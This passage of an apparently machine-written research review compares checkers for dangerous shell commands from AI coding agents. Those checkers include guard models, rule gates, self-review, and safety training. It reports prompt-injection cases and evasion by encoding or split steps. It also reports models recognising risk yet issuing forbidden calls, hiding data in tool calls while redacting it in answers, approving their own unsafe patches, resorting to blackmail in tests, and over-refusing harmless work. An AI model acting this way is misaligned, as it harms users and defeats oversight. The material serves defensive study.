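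Four out of five is 80%, but with so few commands, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The overall figure of 75.91% mostly reflects other dangers, so it is not a good substitute. The largest group was 80 commands that reached outside the folder where the agent was supposed to work. CARE missed 30 of them, which was more than half of all its misses. It caught 92.1% of the commands that targeted passwords and keys.

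The main test therefore provides decent evidence about dangerous shell commands in general, but very little about commands that use encoding to hide a download.

### Why safety models for conversations miss dangerous commands

Llama Guard 3 sorts prompts and answers into categories of harmful content. A threat or a request for help with a crime usually contains words that reveal the harm, but a command that deletes a system's logs might contain only a program name, two options and a path. To recognize the danger, a model has to know what the program does and why those files matter.

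Liu and colleagues also ran these models with their makers' standard prompts, which were not written for shell commands. They describe this as a test of how well the models transfer to a new task. The models might do better with instructions about commands.

Research on other agent actions supports this explanation. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested safety models on individual agent steps, such as sending a message or changing a file. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe steps when the user's request was itself harmful, but only 22% in AgentDojo, a prompt injection test in which the user's request is innocent. Qwen3Guard, a similar model from Alibaba, dropped from 85% to 2%.

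*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Llama Guard 3, from 85% on a set of selected violations to 54% on AgentDojo's injections, with false-positive rates of about 10% on both. The gap between 22% and 54% suggests the result depends a lot on how researchers present an attack to the model. But the paper gives the same explanation, that a list of harmful content "transfers only partly" to the rules an agent should follow.

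In *Poly-Guard* (2025), three classifiers also missed most requests for insecure code. Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of them, its successor Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.5%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none.

Granite Guardian made the opposite kind of error. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some existing guards blocked too many harmless actions, while others missed too many unsafe ones. A low false-positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a guard understands commands, since the guard may flag very little.

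### Scanners for insecure code

Code Shield, a filter for code written by Meta's Llama models, searches for insecure practices in seven programming languages. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested its detector on 50 hand-labeled model outputs per language. The detector caught 79% of the insecure outputs, and 96% of the outputs it flagged were insecure.

Newer results are much less encouraging. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared scanners' warnings with other evidence of insecurity, including whether an exploit worked. The scanners found a small part of the insecure code, and their warnings were barely better than chance at identifying it. In one collection they found 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure code, but its tasks had been chosen because scanners flag their solutions.

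Even a perfect scanner for insecure code could miss a dangerous download-and-execute command. Such scanners detect flaws that an attacker could exploit later, and the command may have no such flaw.

### Obfuscated and unfamiliar commands

Liu and colleagues also tested the checkers on three other sets of dangerous commands. They made one by obfuscating each of 50 commands in five ways. The other two came from GTFOBins and from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code. The GTFOBins commands used only programs that the researchers had set aside when they wrote CARE's rules.

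Each set had an equal number of harmless commands, so the detection rate follows from the published F1 and false-positive rate (FPR):

detection rate = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1)

On the obfuscated commands, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.70% and a false-positive rate of 4.40%. If half of those commands were dangerous, it caught about 88% of the dangerous ones (0.917 × 1.044 / 1.083). The table compares Llama Guard 3 with CARE on all four sets.

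| Dangerous commands | CARE: detection | CARE: false positives | Llama Guard 3: detection | Llama Guard 3: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (220) | 76% | 0.9% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Obfuscated (250) | 89% | 11.6% | 88% | 4.4% |
| GTFOBins (69) | 59% | 13.0% | 65% | 5.8% |
| Exploit-DB (123) | 54% | 8.1% | 56% | 6.5% |

CARE's F1 on the obfuscated commands was 88.62%, about three points below Llama Guard 3's. The two caught almost the same number of dangerous commands, so CARE's lower score comes from its additional false positives. Its false-positive rate was much higher than in the main test, at least partly because the researchers had made the harmless commands harder to classify. In the pool they used, 170 of the 547 harmless commands, such as one to delete temporary files, contained words that look dangerous.

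Llama Guard 3 caught 88% of the obfuscated commands, which is surprising because it caught only 40% in the main test. The 50 originals may have been more blatant than the commands in the main test, and the model may also have reacted to the obfuscation itself. The harmless commands came from NL2Bash and were not obfuscated, so a checker could do well by flagging anything that looked scrambled. Obfuscation detectors in malware research have the same weakness. This test can't show how either checker would treat a harmless encoded command.

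CARE's results also varied with the type of obfuscation. It caught 98% of the commands wrapped in extra layers of shell, 92% of those with nested commands, and 90% of those with altered spacing or split-up words. It did worst on escape sequences and encodings, where it caught 42 of 50, or 84%. The 22 signature rules caught only 12 of those 50. Qwen3-Coder caught all 50 when it judged every command directly, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless commands.

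The 84% detection rate is for several encodings combined, not base64 alone. The detection rates for the five types average 90.8%, two percentage points higher than the overall F1 and false-positive rate imply. The paper does not explain the difference, which amounts to five commands.

The GTFOBins and Exploit-DB results are a more serious problem for CARE. It caught little more than half of the dangerous commands from these sources and had more false positives than Llama Guard 3. On Exploit-DB, the 22 signature rules did better than either CARE or Llama Guard 3, catching about 70% of the dangerous commands and flagging 1.6% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stock destructive phrases in published attack code, which are easy to find by keyword.

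CARE probably had an advantage in the main test. Most of its rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, and most of the dangerous commands in that test came from Atomic Red Team, which labels them by MITRE technique. The researchers tried to limit this overlap but acknowledge that some may remain. CARE's performance on new kinds of commands will therefore likely be closer to its results on GTFOBins and Exploit-DB. In these tests, CARE still took only about 12 milliseconds per command, compared with 99 for Llama Guard 3, and it let through fewer successful attacks when a language model had written the commands.

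### Giving a language model written rules

Another kind of gate uses a general language model with a written policy for commands. The experimental Linux shell aegish, for example, undoes some obfuscation, blocks known dangerous patterns by rule, and then has a language model decide whether to allow the command, warn the user or block it. The model's instructions require it to block any command that downloads and runs code, and to assume malice if obfuscation hides a command's purpose.

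The aegish developers tested nine models on 676 malicious commands from GTFOBins and 496 harmless ones. Four models blocked more than 95% of the malicious commands. Gemini 3 Flash blocked the most, at 97.8%, and Llama Primus, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each blocked about 96%. Foundation-Sec-8B blocked the fewest, at about 79%. Every model accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless commands, but the developers counted a warning as acceptance, so a model that often warned about harmless commands could still have scored 100%.

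Larger models did not do better. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 92.0% of the malicious commands. Its safety filters returned an empty answer to another 21, which counted as misses, and counting them as blocked would raise its score to 95.1%. The hardest category was 34 commands that use ordinary programs to run other commands indirectly, of which the models blocked 57% on average.

These results look much better than CARE's 59% on GTFOBins, but the tests were different. The aegish prompt describes several of the tricks in the catalog, whereas CARE was tested on programs that its GTFOBins rules did not cover. The aegish benchmark also has no commands altered to evade a checker, so it provides no evidence about encoded commands. Still, the results suggest that a capable model with clear instructions can recognize many dangerous commands that a general safety model would miss.

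In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) measured how much the wording of such instructions matters. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Beno tested 22 of these models and two general ones on invented actions by coding agents, including shell commands, file edits and messages. The models had to decide which rules each action matched, such as those covering permanent data deletion or downloading and running code.

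Jev 1.14, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, detected 89.3% of the rule matches when given a one-sentence definition of each rule. But it also raised at least one false alarm on 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). Its false-positive rate for a single rule was only 2.49%, but the main test applied 23 rules to every action, so the false alarms added up.

Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Jev's detection rate rose to 98.2%, and it raised false alarms on only 12 of the 252 harmless actions, or 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models that were still available. For the ten strongest, detection changed by at most half a percentage point when Beno replaced the program names in the examples with general descriptions. These models could apparently already identify what the programs do, and the examples clarified which actions the policy prohibits.

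The size of the improvement is less certain, because language models wrote and labeled the actions. The labels follow the same detailed boundaries as the examples, so a model given only the short definition could lose points for a reasonable interpretation. But the improvement carried over to 16 new scenarios, where Jev's detection rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%. The study did not test how well the models resist deliberate deception. Beno works for Agent Approve, which uses these models in its product.

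The final test included 55 actions that matched the download-and-execute rule, eleven times as many as in CARE's main test. But the paper reports only combined results for all the rules, so it doesn't show how many of those 55 the models caught.

A checker also needs to see the whole action. When Beno cut actions longer than 16 kibibytes to their first 16 kibibytes, the detection rate of ten models fell from 100% to 65.2%. Only 20 actions were that long, so the exact figure is uncertain.

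### Giving the checker the rest of the task

CARE and the models in Beno's main test judged each action without the user's request. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard, a model that also receives the request and the agent's earlier steps. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to planted instructions, and finally whether the action is safe.

On AgentDojo, TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe steps, and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o received the same context and caught every unsafe step, but it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. The context alone was therefore not enough, and the guard also needed training to use it.

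Zheng and colleagues designed the training data for their guard, StepGuard, to address this problem. They generated sets of simulated tasks that are identical up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Each set also includes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so the guard cannot learn to treat a particular tool as a sign of danger.

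They then reduced the guard's tendency to block too much. During training, they measured its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions separately and gave more weight to the type with lower accuracy. The gap between the two accuracies was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 under ordinary training.

StepGuard classified 95.7% of AgentDojo steps correctly, compared with 73.0% for Llama Guard 3. But when the user's request was itself harmful, Llama Guard 3 did better, scoring 82.2% to StepGuard's 73.8%. A guard trained on agents' actions does not fully replace one trained on harmful content, so a developer might reasonably use both.

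As a live guard on two sets of tasks, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. These results are only indirect evidence about shell commands, because one of the two sets, AgentDojo, consists of office work, travel, banking and Slack messages.

*AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The safeguards reduced the share of runs with abnormal behavior from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the agent handled 62.7% of adversarial steps correctly, up from 25.0%. But it refused too much in 58 of 300 runs (19.3%), and the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 49% to 42%.

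### Rules that ask a person

A gate can also refer doubtful commands to the user. The guard that Shan and colleagues built for OpenClaw combines a list of safe commands, a check for suspicious intent, pattern rules and limits on where risky tools may run. In their tests, it held any action of medium or higher risk until a person approved it.

OpenClaw was tested against 47 attacks with each of six language models. Without the guard, the models stopped 17% to 83% of the attacks. The guard raised this range to 19% to 92%. It stopped eight more attacks with GPT-5.3 Codex and four more with Claude Opus 4.6, but only one more with DeepSeek V3.2. Across all six models, it stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that had succeeded without it, or about 12%.

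This is much lower than the 57% that Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of the guard caught in their main test. Many of Shan and colleagues' attacks did not depend on an obviously dangerous command. Some were requests for the agent to open a file outside its folder, and others consisted of several harmless-looking steps, which the guard judged separately.

Three of the 47 attacks used encoded commands. The guard was supposed to recognize base64 text that a command decodes and passes to a shell, but DeepSeek V3.2 still carried out all three attacks with the guard turned on.

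## Can a model recognize danger in its own commands, and can it be trained to?

When DeepSeek V3.2 carried out three encoded attacks with a guard turned on, both the model and the guard failed. A model that reliably recognized danger in its own commands would stop before sending them to the guard. Current models can often recognize a dangerous command, especially when it appears in a new conversation. They are less reliable when the command appears in their own earlier output, and they sometimes recognize a problem and go ahead anyway.

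Training can make this kind of misbehavior much rarer on tests, but the improvement does not always extend to situations unlike the training examples.

### Who reviews the command?

The software around an assistant can get a second judgment on a command in several ways. The simplest is to prompt the model about its command in the same conversation, where the context still includes the user's request and any planted instructions. This adds little computation because the software can reuse the model's earlier processing of the conversation.

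Another option is to open a new conversation with the same model and show it only the command. The new conversation doesn't include the hostile web page or file, so only text inside the command can mislead the model. But it also doesn't show whether the user asked for a download. The developer can include the original conversation to supply that information, but this also brings back any planted instructions.

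The developer can also use a different model as an output classifier in place of the self-check. A different model may detect problems that the first one misses, but it costs extra to run and may be less capable with shell commands.

### Do models rate their own work too leniently?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In another, the action was in the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the user presented the same action in a new conversation.

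One of their tests closely resembles the prompt injection behind many dangerous commands. The researchers took programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and added code comments disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to do unsafe things such as running shell commands insecurely or adding unsafe dependencies. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

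The bias was stronger for bad work than for good work, which makes it more harmful. The researchers checked the model's ratings of ordinary SWE-bench patches by running each project's tests. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a correct patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one (an AUC of 0.99). This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous reply and 89% when the patch and the rating were in the same reply.

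In a simulated office where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect. When the patch was in a new conversation, statements about who wrote it usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it.

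The bias was also much weaker in the coding tests when the researchers inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the rating model had written it. With patches from another source, the AUC was 0.99 in both formats that had done worse on the model's own patches. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of commands from elsewhere could therefore miss the problem.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how strong the bias would be in a coding session with hundreds of steps. They also didn't test shell commands separately. But their remedy, moving the action and the transcript into a new conversation, is easy to apply and largely avoids the bias.

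In earlier work they cite, Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output, which fits the same pattern. Other studies they cite, however, suggest that a new conversation may not be enough. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced models' preference for their own writing to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it wherever it appears. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favor the output of closely related models, so a checker from the same family may share some of the bias.

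### One model, two prompts

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Liu and colleagues, who built the CARE gate, had Qwen3-Coder-30B judge every command in their tests twice, once with a generic request to judge the command and once with a list of threats to look for.

In the main test, the generic prompt detected 63.18% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flagged 17.02% of the harmless ones. The list of threats raised the detection rate to 67.27% and lowered the false-positive rate to 11.25%. The table also includes the three other sets of commands, with detection rates calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

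| Dangerous commands | Generic prompt: detection | Generic prompt: false positives | Threat list: detection | Threat list: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (220) | 63% | 17% | 67% | 11% |
| Obfuscated (250) | 97% | 30% | 98% | 25% |
| GTFOBins (69) | 90% | 32% | 88% | 23% |
| Exploit-DB (123) | 71% | 28% | 72% | 22% |

With the list, the model caught nine more dangerous commands in the main test and wrongly flagged 19 fewer harmless ones. On the other sets, detection hardly changed, but the false positive rate fell by five to nine percentage points. The model could apparently already recognize most of these dangers, and the list mainly helped it recognize what was safe. Beno's decision models likewise raised fewer false alarms when they had examples of what each rule did not cover.

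With either prompt, Qwen caught more of the obfuscated and unfamiliar commands than CARE did, but it flagged roughly two to three times as many harmless ones. Replacing the gate with Qwen would therefore interrupt users far more often.

These figures only approximate a self-check. Neither prompt included the conversation, so the model could not check what the user had asked for. It also hadn't written the commands in these four sets, so any leniency toward its own work would not appear in the figures.

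### When the judge also wrote the commands

Liu and colleagues came closer to a real self-check by using 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder itself had written. They used prompts from RedCode, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether coding agents will write or run risky code. RedCode already ran agents' code in a sandbox, which shows what an agent does as well as what it writes in reply.

Without any gate, 449 of Qwen's 600 commands (74.83%) ran successfully in the sandbox. With CARE's fixed rules alone, 37.33% passed the gate and ran. When Liu and colleagues added Qwen as the judge of doubtful cases, the share rose to 52.50%.

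The published rates imply that Qwen released 92 commands that the rules would have blocked, and 91 of them ran. In the main test, it had released only three commands, all harmless. The judge that slightly improved CARE on commands from public collections therefore made it much less safe on commands from the same model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the judge and the attacker were the same model and tended to phrase commands alike. Wataoka and colleagues' findings make this plausible, since Qwen's own commands would be familiar to it even in a new conversation. But Liu and colleagues did not replace Qwen with a judge from another model family, so they could not separate this effect from other causes.

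Their other results suggest the shared model is at most part of the explanation. The table compares each checker's detection in the main test with the share of the 449 working commands it blocked, calculated from the published rates.

| Checker | Dangerous commands detected in the main test | Qwen's working commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, rules only | 76% | 50% |
| CARE with Qwen as judge | 76% | 30% |
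| Qwen with the threat list | 67% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30% | 6% |
| Granite Guardian | 82% | 65% |

Every checker, including those unrelated to Qwen, did worse on Qwen's commands. The detection rates of Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard fell by an even larger proportion than Qwen's did. The generated commands may have looked more ordinary, or some of them may have done no real harm. Granite Guardian blocked the most, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless commands in the three additional sets.

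The researchers counted a command as harmful if it passed the gate and ran successfully. They describe this count as a way to compare gates, not a measure of how often a computer would be compromised. The sandbox also blocked connections to other machines, so a download-and-execute command could not have fetched anything from the internet.

Even so, the test is a good reason not to let a model overrule fixed rules about its own commands. Liu and colleagues recommend the rules-only version for developers who care more about preventing harm than avoiding interruptions.

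### Refusing in words but acting anyway

Recognizing danger is useful only if it changes what the model does, and research before 2026 suggested that it does not always. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured refusals and actions in the same run. They tested three American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7), giving each simulated tools for work in areas such as finance, law and running computer systems. The requests were for forbidden actions, such as retrieving patients' records, and most used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training.

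The researchers used fixed rules to record every forbidden tool call and text patterns to identify refusals in the model's final answer. They counted a "GAP" when the model made at least one forbidden call, then refused in its final answer without revealing personal data there.

All six models at least occasionally made a forbidden tool call in a run where they also refused, even when their instructions told them to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool. Under those instructions, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%), compared with about 7% for Claude.

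These results are harder to interpret because the refusal was in the final answer, after all the tool calls had ended. A model might have retrieved the data, recognized the problem and declined to pass it on. Such a late self-check is better than none when the danger is revealing information, but it is much less useful for a download-and-execute command, because the program has already run by the time the model refuses.

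Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort the unsafe runs by type of failure. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, Claude recognized the risk in its written reasoning and then proceeded. In one example, it identified a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security, but then requested four secret credentials. It reasoned that the system's access controls would determine whether the user had permission.

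The access controls blocked that request, but the example shows a danger in having several layers of protection. If a model relies on the gate to stop bad commands and the gate's designer relies on the model not to write them, a bad command may run. The keyword sorting was rough, so the proportion is approximate.

GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its answer while sending the real values in a tool call, the structured request that the application runs. A checker therefore needs to read the tool call as well as the answer.

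Blocking forbidden calls did not noticeably discourage the models from trying them, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 percentage points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data appeared in the final answer, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model. It can therefore prevent harm even if it doesn't make the model more cautious.

None of these tools was a shell. The scenarios about running computer systems are probably the closest to an assistant's work in a terminal, and they were among the hardest. Under neutral instructions, the six models avoided a forbidden call in only 21% of those runs on average.

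Monitoring a model's written reasoning might catch cases like Claude's, but this may become less effective as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, where Lindsey works, studies what happens inside models and now puts more effort into monitoring that internal activity directly.

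### Training with examples and reasons

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. The second stage usually includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. To teach it to refuse dangerous requests, developers can include examples of an assistant refusing them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such examples work. It studied serious misbehavior in invented situations, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. This misbehavior is very different from writing a malicious command, but the same training methods could apply to both.

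Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the researchers' tests before the additional training. The researchers wrote situations similar to the tests, in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

They then generated new example transcripts by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The new transcripts contained more discussion of why the assistant was refusing. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

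For shell commands, this suggests that an example explaining the reason for a refusal would teach more than one containing only the refusal. The reason might be that the installation step came from a web page that the user had only asked the model to summarize. A model that learned this reason could apply it to both plain and encoded commands.

### Training on a written policy

The most efficient training data in the study put the user, instead of the AI, in a difficult situation. The researchers based it on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and produced it as follows:

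1. They divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could cover.
2. Claude wrote a request from a user who needed advice on a difficult problem, then reviewed and improved the request.
3. Claude drafted an answer, with instructions to follow the constitution.
4. Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match it more closely.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the finished conversations.

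This data also reduced misbehavior to about 1%, using about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of imitation tests. Without the rewriting in step 4, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorized what to do in the test.

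A policy for commands could be much more specific. For example, it could require the assistant to download only programs the user asked for and to decode hidden text before deciding whether to run it. The aegish shell already gives models similar rules in a prompt. Training could make a model follow such rules even when an application's developer leaves them out of the prompt.

### Reinforcement learning and its grader

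In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be another model or a program that checks the result. This lets the model learn from its own attempts, including mistakes that nobody thought to put in the training examples.

The method depends heavily on the grader. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting transcripts for fine-tuning using scores from an existing Anthropic model that grades Claude's answers. This worked even less well than keeping every transcript in which the assistant avoided the unethical option. They believe the grader was a poor judge of appropriate behavior in these situations.

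The training tasks also need to resemble the work the assistant will do. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement learning tasks for avoiding harm were conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in this training largely caused the misbehavior they studied. A similar gap might help explain why some of the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested refused in words but still made forbidden tool calls.

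Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to these tasks and made the instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, it improved faster on the tests of misbehavior than a model trained only on the original conversations. The difference was small but statistically significant.

### Harmless cases that look dangerous

A model can avoid every dangerous command by refusing to run anything. In the *Mind the GAP* tests, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time.

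DeepSeek showed the same effect. Instructions that encouraged tool use for some reason made it use tools less, which raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%. Most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers excluded runs without tool calls.

Refusing to act was appropriate in these tests because the requests were for forbidden data, but the same habit would make an assistant useless for legitimate work. Developers can prevent this by training on pairs of similar cases that need different responses, much as Zheng and colleagues did for StepGuard.

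For download-and-execute commands, the safe example in a training pair might be a user asking to install a named developer tool from its own website, and the dangerous one a skill whose instructions say it won't work until an unrelated program is installed. Encoding needs its own pairs, such as a command that saves a base64 block as an image and one that passes it to a shell. A model trained only on the dangerous examples could learn to refuse every installer or every block of base64.

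### Does training carry over to new situations?

Kutasov and colleagues' results show why a model shouldn't be judged by tests that resemble its training. Training on imitations of the real tests nearly eliminated the misbehavior those tests measured, but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers consider this risky because the tests can no longer reveal a problem that remains.

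The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods instead of the imitation tests.

Those broader methods generalized better. The model trained on advice to users scored best overall on misbehavior in the audit, although its training data looked much less like the original tests. The benefits of training on the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

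Other research also suggests that a written policy can influence what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior before the usual fine-tuning. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

Some more targeted training has generalized well too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For each problem, the agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to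 succeed by learning the quirks of one test.

The problem is far from solved, though. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

No public study appears to have trained an assistant to recognize encoded download-and-execute commands, and it isn't clear how well the results on blackmail or deception would apply to them. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a problem is sensible when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one jailbreak. Recognizing commands that visibly decode text and then run it in a shell may be narrow enough for this to work.

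The danger extends beyond encoded commands, because an attacker can use plain text or split the download and the execution into separate commands. A model that had learned only what encoded commands usually look like would have the same weakness as a signature rule. To find out whether it had learned more, researchers would need to test it on encodings and sequences of steps that were absent from its training, along with harmless encoded commands. They would also need to record whether it withheld the dangerous command, since it could refuse in its answer and still issue the command.

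## How often are harmless commands blocked, and at what cost?

The official instructions for many developer tools involve downloading a script and running it immediately. A checker that blocks every download-and-execute command will block those too. Dangerous commands are probably rare in ordinary work, so even a checker with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

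### Official commands that look like attacks

The installation page for Rust, a programming language, recommends a command for Mac and Linux that downloads a script from the project's site and pipes it into a shell. Astral's *Installing uv* gives a command of the same form for uv, one of the tools that OpenHands installed this way in Kozak and colleagues' study. The Windows version of the uv command also loosens PowerShell's execution policy, a setting that can block scripts from the internet. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, asks Mac users to do much the same thing as a ClickFix victim, which is to paste a line into Terminal that downloads a script from GitHub and runs it in Bash.

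Anthropic's *Advanced setup* recommends this kind of command for installing Claude Code. One of the Windows versions downloads a script, runs it and then deletes it, which in another setting would look like an attempt to hide evidence. Yet Anthropic lists downloading and executing code among the actions that Claude Code's automatic checker blocks by default.

CARE would very likely block Rust's command, although Liu and colleagues don't report testing it. By their formula, starting a download program adds 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 to the score, and piping into a shell adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The total of 0.22 is in the warning range, and a match with one of CARE's download rules could raise it above the blocking threshold. If the command went to the language model instead, the model's instructions would allow it to approve only commands with no "remote execution chain".

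Liu and colleagues count pipes from a download into a shell as attacks in their test data, so blocking one isn't exactly a mistake. The harmless commands they describe are mostly for tasks like searching files, building software and managing code. CARE's false-positive rate of 0.91% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would stop a legitimate installation.

Encoded commands also have ordinary uses. *The Exclusion Ratchet* mentions that deployment tools, which install and configure software across an organization's computers, may legitimately run encoded PowerShell. According to Hendler and colleagues' figures, at least 2.7% of clean PowerShell commands on Microsoft's network were encoded.

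The closest measurement for unencoded installers comes from Kozak and colleagues' study, in which about one in 800 of Claude 4 Sonnet's steps was an unchecked download. The study's tasks involved a lot of setup work, so the rate in everyday coding may be lower.

### What share of alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are real is the same quantity as precision. It depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

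share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a command is dangerous and the checker flags it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that a command is harmless and the checker flags it.

Liu and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. CARE catches about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands. It also blocks 0.91% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 90. About 46% of the 166 alarms are for dangerous commands.

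The 1% is only an illustration, and Liu and colleagues say that the true figure cannot be determined from public collections of commands. The table uses the detection and false-positive rates from their main test to show how much the results change as this percentage varies.

| Dangerous commands | Real alarms, CARE | Real alarms, Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 1.8% |
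| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, CARE would raise about 120 false alarms for every real one. People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the danger is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to software that looks for intruders on a network, and argues that the false alarm rate, not the ability to recognize attacks, limits such a system.

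If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous command would raise the share of CARE's alarms that are real only from 0.8% to 1.1%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise the share to 1.6%. For half the alarms to be real, CARE could wrongly flag only about one harmless command in 13,000. Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of the argument, that the false-positive rate needed may sometimes be too low to achieve.

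Proving that a checker had reached such a rate would also be hard. Even if the checker raised no false alarms, a test would need roughly 40,000 harmless commands to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 13,000. CARE's main test had only 329, and CARE flagged three of them. With so few errors, the true false-positive rate on similar commands could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%. The true rate behind the 46% in Liu and colleagues' example could be from about 22% to 71%.

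On the three other sets of commands, CARE flagged between 8% and 13% of the harmless ones. If 1% of commands were dangerous, only 4% to 7% of the commands it flagged would be dangerous. Many of the harmless commands contained dangerous-looking words, so these results probably overstate how often CARE would raise false alarms in everyday use.

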